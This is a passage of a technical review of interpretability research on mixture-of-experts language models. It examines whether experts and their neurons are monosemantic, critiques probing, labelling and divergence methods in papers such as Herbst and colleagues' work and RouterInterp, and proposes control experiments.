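| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 0.35 | 36 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.67 | 256 | 313 | 0.90 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.05 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.72 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.97 |

Five models with equally good neurons would thus appear to differ by up to 0.10 and would rank in the same order as in the reported results. The real effect could be smaller, because experts share many test tokens and so make some of the same errors, or larger, because routers don't spread tokens evenly. An expert that received eight tokens would have only two for testing, too few for a perfect score to be meaningful. The paper mentions no minimum number of tokens per expert.

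It is unclear how much of the mixtures' lead is luck. Researchers could find out by scoring the chosen expert on a third set of tokens that played no part in choosing it. They could also give the dense models the same number of tries, for example by dividing each layer of OLMo-1B into 64 random groups of neurons, testing each group on a random eighth of the tokens, and reporting the best group's score. If OLMo-1B's scores rose to OLMoE's level, the number of tries could explain OLMoE's lead without any difference in the neurons themselves.

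### What has the router already done?

The router selects which tokens each expert processes. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the router as a coarse filter. They excluded tokens that the router did not send to an expert so that they could measure how the expert represents the concept internally.

Measuring a neuron only on the tokens its expert receives is reasonable, because the neuron does nothing on other tokens. If a neuron would respond to both brackets and French verbs, but the router sends its expert only brackets, the neuron responds only to brackets in practice. It is then monosemantic partly because of the router, as well as its own weights.

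The filter also makes the test easier in a way that is harder to defend. Suppose an expert receives 40% of the tokens with a concept, and one of its neurons detects those perfectly. On the tokens the expert receives, the neuron's F1 is 1. Over all 5,000 tokens, it misses the other 60% of the tokens with the concept, so its F1 is only 0.57. To get a perfect score, a neuron in a dense model has to detect every token with the concept, but a neuron in an expert only has to detect the ones the router sends to that expert.

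A concept could therefore be spread over many experts, each with its own neuron for it, and still appear to belong to a single neuron. A graph in the paper's appendix shows some sign of this. It counts the experts in each layer whose scores came within 95% of the best. Its scale reaches 40 for OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, so a large share of the experts seem to have done almost equally well on some concepts. These may be easy concepts, such as whether a token contains a digit.

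Filtering can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. If 98% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.99. Choosing the best expert would then favour experts with lopsided samples, regardless of what their neurons encode. The paper mentions no rebalancing after the filter and no baseline for the probes.

Gurnee and colleagues checked their results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which treats the two classes evenly and does not reward always answering "yes". That check would be easy to apply here, but probing the dense model on exactly the tokens each expert received would be a more informative control. If the dense neurons then did as well as the expert neurons, the experts' advantage would come from how their tokens were filtered.

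### Does sparser routing make neurons cleaner?

Herbst and colleagues also found that Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per token, had noticeably lower scores than sparser mixtures such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. The graph's scale is labelled from 0.90 to 1.00, so the average scores can't have differed by much more than 0.1.

The graph groups the six mixtures into four levels of active share: 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. Those values match the appendix if we count shared experts, which process every token, as active. Counted this way, three of the four levels contain only one model each, so at those levels a model's peculiarities would look like effects of its active share.

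The models at the two ends differ in many ways besides active share:

| | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Active share | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 128 |
| Neurons per expert | 14,336 | 768 |
| Layers | 32 | 48 |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |

They also come from different companies. Even Mixtral and its dense counterpart, Pythia-12b, belong to different model families and use different activation functions.

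The number of probes is again a concern because it rises as the active share falls, from 256 at the first level to between 768 and about 1,850 at the second, about 3,050 at the third and 6,144 at the last. The average number of test tokens per probe falls at the same time. Chance alone would therefore produce a trend in the reported direction.

In the preprint, Herbst and colleagues wrote that the results confirm that polysemanticity is "a direct function of the routing sparsity", but in the conference version they describe "a systematic relationship" between the two. The more cautious wording is justified because none of the comparisons varied the active share alone. In their summary for a general audience, they still go beyond the probe results by saying that units in mixtures tend to respond to one concept at a time. Showing this would require testing what else those units respond to.

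In the conference version, Herbst and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test the largest mixtures, such as DeepSeek-V3, though they expect the same result there. They don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and think some superposition probably remains, possibly also between experts.

### Training experts to be interpretable

For *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which allowed a more controlled comparison. They began with small dense language models trained to predict written records of chess games. Chess is useful here because the state of the board is known after every move.

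To score a model, they used each neuron in one layer as a detector for properties of the board, such as whether a certain square holds a knight. They took the best neuron's F1 score for each property and called the average of these scores "coverage". Models with more neurons per layer had higher coverage. Most models with fewer neurons active at a time did too, although the sparsest models didn't always have the highest coverage.

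The MoE-X model is based on the idea that a mixture of experts is already a wide, sparse layer. If we join the neurons of all its experts into one long list and multiply each activation by its expert's router weight, we get a single large layer in which most entries are zero. MoE-X makes this layer sparser in two ways.

The first change is to use ReLU inside the experts, so that many activations are exactly zero. The second is a router that picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Computing all the activations first would defeat the purpose of a mixture, so the router estimates the number from the weights. It treats the inputs to an expert's $D$ neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

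$$\text{expected active neurons}\approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 predicts 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1 predicts 325, so the router would prefer the second expert. These estimates correlated very strongly with the true sparsity. Because the same weights determine both the routing and the activations, training also pushes the experts to become sparser.

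#### Results on chess

The main chess comparison matched mixtures and dense models on the number of active parameters. The mixtures used two of eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons, and the dense models had 4,096 neurons. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from the activations.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, standard activation function | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
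| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary mixture (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with the sparse router only | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Mixture with ReLU only | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture's coverage was 0.068 higher than the dense model's, with almost the same loss, which independently supports Herbst and colleagues' finding. The routing filter can't explain this difference, because Yang and colleagues multiplied activations by the router weight before scoring them, so a neuron counts as silent on positions its expert doesn't process.

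The number of neurons could still explain the mixtures' higher coverage. The mixtures had 16,384 neurons to choose from, four times as many as the dense models, and coverage uses only the best neuron for each property. In the earlier experiments, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any mixture in the table. The training may have differed between the two experiments, but the result suggests that width alone can raise coverage considerably.

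MoE-X's own changes barely affected coverage, which rose from 0.424 to 0.428. They improved reconstruction much more, and nearly all of that gain came from ReLU. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so activation sparsity doesn't help in every design.

Two other designs in the comparison, Monet and PEER, divide a layer into many very small experts. Monet's two versions had coverage of 0.312 and 0.283, and PEER's was 0.323, so all three did worse than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortcut in these routers that makes the scores of different experts depend on one another. Herbst and colleagues cite PEER as an example of the trend towards extreme sparsity, which they think may be the key to fully monosemantic models, but the design didn't have that effect on this small chess task.

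#### Results on text

Yang and colleagues also trained small and medium versions of MoE-X on web text. On one standard test set, the small version had a perplexity of 19.42 and the medium version 14.78, where lower perplexity means better predictions. The dense models scored 22.83 and 17.19, and the ordinary mixture-of-experts models scored 18.36 and 15.43. However, the dense models used fewer parameters per token (124 million against 180 million at the small size).

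They chose the 1,000 neurons for their test of interpretability on text at random, which avoids the problem of picking the best neuron. For each neuron, one language model wrote a short description from texts that activated it. A second model then used the description to judge whether each of 200 other texts would activate the neuron. Half of these texts did activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, so a description that fitted only the strongest activations would do badly.

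The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the small dense model, and the medium one did better. These results are better evidence about typical neurons than any score for the best ones. But MoE-X was designed to be sparse, and the medium version was larger than the dense model the autoencoder was trained on. A neuron's description can also be accurate and still name two concepts. Running the same test on random neurons from OLMoE and OLMo-1B, and counting the unrelated concepts each description names, would address this section's question more directly than another search for the best neuron.

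## Does a whole expert in a language model do one thing?

Two papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, give opposite answers. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, each with a job such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, conclude that a typical expert handles several narrow topics with little in common, such as medical conditions and electronic components. The two groups disagree partly because they looked at different tokens. Herbst and colleagues described what an expert does when its output is strongest, while Lasy and colleagues tried to account for every token the router sends it.

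### Labelling experts by their strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran about two million tokens of varied text through the models, in sequences of 32 tokens. For each expert, they then:

1. scored every token by the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$, and gave each sequence the score of its highest-scoring token;
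2. kept the 40 sequences with the highest scores;
3. showed 20 of them to a language model, along with the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks, and had it write a one-sentence description of the expert's role;
4. gave the description to a scorer, also a language model, with 10 more of the 40 sequences and 10 that highlighted other experts' tokens, and had it decide which ones fitted.

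The score in step 1 measures how far the expert moves a token's vector, not just whether the router selected it.

Most experts' labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the sparsest routing of the three models, were above 0.9. A scorer that always answered "yes" would get 0.67 because the test set is balanced, so these scores are good but not as far above the baseline as they look. According to the labels, some experts complete word fragments such as chemical suffixes, some continue a phrase after "and" or "or", and one promotes the vocabulary of patents. An expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and its label got a perfect score.

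All this evidence comes from a tiny part of what each expert processes. The 40 sequences are less than 0.1% of the roughly 62,500 in the sample. The average expert in OLMoE gets an eighth of all tokens, so if the router assigned each token independently, that expert would process at least one token in about 99% of the sequences. The scorer's positive examples come from the same 40 sequences as the explainer's, so a label can get a perfect score without fitting anything else the expert does.

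Some labels were too narrow even for those 40 sequences. The explainer labelled one OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 examples contained "i.e." The expert also helped to complete file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle", and the label fitted only three of the scorer's ten positive examples. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's focus on the most frequent case. But an expert with several unrelated functions could produce the same low score, so the procedure can't distinguish a bad label from a polysemantic expert.

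### Sentences written to test a label

A good score doesn't show that the expert affects the model's predictions in the way its label suggests. To test whether it does, Herbst and colleagues took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 test sentences for each expert from its label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one's output raised the target word's score, which they estimated with a linear approximation.

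The expert usually ranked first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it at all 80% of the time.

Both figures need a baseline. Only eight of the 64 experts are active for each token and the rest contribute nothing, so a selected expert ranks in the top eight unless it *lowers* the target word's score. Ranking in the top eight therefore shows little more than that the router selected the expert. An expert picked at random also goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens on average, so 80% on the control sentences is about what chance would produce. The contrast with the matching sentences, for which the router selected these experts consistently, is better evidence. Ranking first is also informative, because a selected expert would do so only an eighth of the time by chance.

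Because the sentences come from the label, the test can confirm the job that the label names but can't reveal any others, so an expert with ten unrelated jobs could still pass. The researchers estimated each expert's contribution but didn't remove the expert, so we don't know whether the model would have predicted the word without it.

### How far an expert departs from its layer

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without labels. They divided the model's vocabulary into $k$ clusters of related tokens, with $k$ ranging from 10 to 5,000. With 10 clusters, each covers a broad category, while with 5,000, one cluster holds little more than words about bees. For each expert, they found the share of its tokens in each cluster, $P$, and compared it with the average over all experts in the layer, $Q$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

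$$S=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The score is 0 if the expert's distribution over clusters matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions share no clusters. For example, if the layer's average is split 50–50 between two clusters and the expert's is split 90–10, the score is 0.15.

An expert that processes few tokens will differ from the layer's average by chance. To correct for this, the researchers simulated a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from that average, and subtracted its expected score from the real expert's score. They computed the score in two ways, once from the tokens that the router sends to the expert and once from the tokens that the expert's output promotes.

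In OLMoE's late layers, the output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains. The invented experts below show what such a rise can establish. Their vocabulary has ten equally common topics, each made up of 100 narrow clusters.

| Tokens that the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 1,000 clusters |
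|---|---|---|
| All of one broad topic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One narrow cluster | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Ten narrow clusters, one from each topic | 0 | 0.96 |

A steep rise is evidence that an expert isn't a broad domain expert, since a domain expert's score stays flat. But the score rises even more steeply for an expert with ten unrelated specialities than for an expert with one. The bracket-closing expert's output score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000, which looks more like the expert with ten specialities. It may still have a single job, because the tokens that close LaTeX expressions appear in many subjects and may be scattered over several clusters. The divergence shows that an expert is unusual, but not whether it is unusual in one way or in many.

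### Predicting the router's choices

The router computes its scores linearly from a token's vector, so Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in that vector, called features, that account for its choices. They then trained a linear classifier for each expert to predict from the active features whether the router would select it. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, which uses four of its 32 experts per layer for each token, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. But in one of the five layers tested, a classifier that used an equal number of the vector's own entries did better than one that used the features.

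To find the features that matter most to an expert, Lasy and colleagues used the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. If an expert's score is 2.0 and the threshold is 1.5, the margin is 0.5. Removing a feature that adds 0.8 to the margin would lower it to −0.3, so the router would select another expert. They estimated these contributions from gradients. They looked for features that contribute more when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

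The researchers then had a language model describe the top 20 features of each expert and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters. An average expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE, while random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The researchers conclude that experts are somewhat coherent in theme but respond to many unrelated topics, which they call superposed specialization. For example, the features of one expert in gpt-oss-20b cover bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

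They suggest two reasons why training might produce this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features can share neurons in superposition. Second, training includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so if a batch contains only a few topics, the penalty pushes tokens from the same topic towards different experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, because its batches of four million tokens should contain many topics.

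Lasy and colleagues compare their counts with a single cluster, which they treat as the prediction for an expert with one coherent domain. This is too strict because both models send each token to an eighth of the experts. Even if the router always sent each cluster's tokens to the same group of experts, the average expert would serve an eighth of the 50 clusters, or about six. The measured counts are roughly halfway between what this division and a random one would give. The counts also don't show how closely related the clusters are, so an expert for anatomy, diseases and surgery could get the same count as one for diseases, diodes and spices.

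#### Are the descriptions accurate?

The researchers had a language model describe each expert after showing it passages for 45 features. For each feature, some passages came from tokens that the router sent to the expert, and others came from tokens that it sent elsewhere even though the feature was active. A scorer then judged 15 passages in which the router had selected the expert at least once and 85 in which it never had.

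| Basis of the prediction | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from sparse-autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, the features' advantage over the token list is about 65%, though the conference abstract of *RouterInterp* gives an earlier figure of 57%. But the list is a weak baseline. When a language model summarized each expert's most frequent pairs of tokens, its descriptions scored 0.42, and the features' advantage over them was only 18%.

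The descriptions built with Herbst and colleagues' method scored much lower in Lasy and colleagues' study than in the original. On OLMoE, 19% were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues caution that the two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Herbst and colleagues tested only peak examples, used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and had a more lenient scorer.

The share of positives can change which method scores higher. On gpt-oss-20b, the feature-based descriptions had an average precision of 0.47 and an average recall of 0.64. Another method, based on passages where the router gave the expert high scores, had 0.30 and 0.81. With the same rates of hits and false alarms on a balanced set, the F1 scores would be roughly 0.72 and 0.76, so the router-based method would score higher.

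The feature-based descriptions are long lists of alternatives, and they are accurate partly because they cover more cases. A better score therefore doesn't mean that an expert does more things. We still have to decide whether the items on the list belong together, as with the neuron described as "dog or car".

### Do the two findings conflict?

The two papers' claims are partly compatible. An average expert in either OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b receives an eighth of all tokens, and no topic as narrow as role-playing games makes up an eighth of ordinary text. So an expert that specializes in such a topic will usually receive many other tokens too.

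Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert labeled as predicting the mechanics of role-playing games. The router sends it mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its output is strongest on those that come just before or between game terms. With 5,000 clusters, its divergence is 0.42 for the tokens it promotes but only 0.10 for the tokens it receives, so an input-based measure makes it look like a generalist even though its output completes game jargon.

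A label can also fit the examples and still misdescribe what the expert responds to. Another OLMoE expert had the label "proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", which scored 0.88. On closer inspection, the researchers concluded that the expert responds to letter patterns inside word fragments. Such patterns are common in transliterated names, but the expert also reacted to a fragment of "GuruFocus.com".

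The conflict is over the tokens that an expert receives but its label doesn't cover. If the expert's output hardly matters for those tokens, the label describes its only important job. Lasy and colleagues can't rule this out, because their evidence shows which features lead the router to select an expert, not what the expert then does. If the expert instead does useful work on many of those tokens, the label describes only its most noticeable job. Herbst and colleagues can't rule this out, because they derived their labels from the peaks.

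Using sparse autoencoders doesn't by itself determine the answer. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also uses them and, according to its subtitle, they reveal fine-grained, interpretable specialization. That description could fit an expert with one narrow job or with twenty.

### What experiment would decide?

An experiment to settle whether an expert does one thing would start from a random sample of all the tokens that the router sends to it. Researchers would remove the expert, record how much the loss rises on each token, and add up the increases by topic. As a control, they would also need to remove another expert that the router selected for the same tokens.

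Suppose removing the role-playing expert raises the total loss by 1,000 units. If 900 of those units come from text about games, the label is nearly complete, even if such text makes up only 1% of the expert's tokens. If only 50 units come from text about games and the rest come from recipes, contracts and code, the label leaves out most of what the expert does.

Losses spread over many topics could still come from a single operation, such as choosing a noun after "of". Researchers would also have to compare the expert's outputs on different topics. The expert probably does one general job if its output has much the same effect in recipes and contracts, but it does several if the effects are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues leave open a version of this question, which is whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

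Sorting the tokens by what happens inside the expert, instead of by subject, would help. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 512 features, for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Together, the autoencoders explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When the researchers shuffled which autoencoder went with which expert for every sequence, the figure was 39%.

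Bistras and Johnson think such autoencoders are well suited to testing superposed specialization. If an expert has several unrelated jobs, its features should fall into unrelated groups, and researchers could measure the loss separately for each group. But they haven't yet tested whether people can interpret the features. Geometry also explains some of the difference between 52% and 39%, because each expert can write only into its own subspace, which has at most a quarter of the model's dimensions.

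### Specialization during training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, also from ICML 2026, introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how much experts specialize by meaning, using features extracted with sparse autoencoders. The index both rises and falls during training, and it doesn't keep rising as the model improves. The paper suggests there may be an optimal level of specialization.

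Tracking models through training isn't enough to show that some level of specialization is best, because many other things change at the same time. Researchers would have to raise and lower specialization while keeping the rest of the training the same, and see whether the model gets worse in both cases. An index based on sparse autoencoders may also change because the autoencoders fit some checkpoints better than others. Lasy and colleagues found that their routing predictions for gpt-oss-20b were worst in the layer where the autoencoder reconstructed activations least accurately.

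Another measure barely changes during training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects the most important 6.25% of neurons for each broad domain of text. In OLMoE, after 20 billion tokens of training, sets chosen for the same domain overlapped by about 71%, and sets for different domains by 21%. This gap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points over all 36 checkpoints, so the model separated domains about equally well throughout. It did not always use the same neurons, however, as the correlation between their importance rankings at the start and end of pre-training was only 0.34.

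*Output Dilution* (2026) looks for experts that specialize in moral content and finds none at any of 11 OLMoE checkpoints. At the earliest checkpoint, probes trained on single experts already detected moral content with an average accuracy of 92% in the best layer. Accuracy was nearly equal across experts, and their ranking changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. This is good evidence against a dedicated "moral expert" but weaker evidence about what the experts do, because all the experts in a layer read from the same token vectors. If those vectors already carry the moral content, a probe could find it in an expert that doesn't use it.

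### Layers with thousands of experts

If experts are polysemantic because there are more topics than experts, adding experts should make each one less polysemantic. Most mixture-of-experts models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. Monet (Park et al., 2025) has 262,144, built by pairing two sets of 512 parts, and Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic with far more experts. When Park and colleagues removed the experts that the router used mainly for one subject area, accuracy fell mostly on questions about that area.

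That result shows that deleting a group of experts can remove a subject from a model, which is useful for editing, but it doesn't show that each expert in the group does one thing. A group could hold most of the model's knowledge of biology even if each expert in it handled several unrelated parts of biology. Selecting experts by their preference for a subject also leaves out those without a clear preference.

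Oldfield and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer. Activating selected experts steered the generated text towards a particular theme, but activating many others did not. Like the bar charts for their image classifiers, the successful examples don't show how common specialists are.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* does give a share. Its small language model has eight layers of 1,024 experts, each of which reads one direction of the token's vector and writes one direction. The paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction, but the same could be said of any neuron, including the two rotated neurons in the first section, which each responded to two concepts.

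The researchers judged about 15% of the 8,192 experts to be clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic, based on the ten words each expert promotes most. Another 12% mostly handled very common tokens and formatting fragments, and 8% responded to one concept but promoted words for another. The researchers inspected only the experts' outputs, so some of the 15% may respond to several kinds of input.

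Some of the clear specialists affected the output. Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

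#### Sequences of experts

The unit that does one thing may also be larger than an expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) follows about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and groups the tokens that take the same path through the experts. One group contains words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in all three languages, and another contains brand names such as Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald. The paper concludes that the path is the natural unit to interpret, not the expert.

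Some of this coherence is unsurprising because paths are so specific. Even if a path recorded only one of the 32 experts in each layer, there would be about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one probably already have very similar vectors. *What MoE Routing Controls* notes that some researchers attribute apparent specialization to how the model arranges its token vectors. A fair baseline would be groups of tokens whose vectors are equally similar but whose paths differ. If those groups were just as coherent, the path would be a convenient index of meaning but would add no information beyond the vectors.
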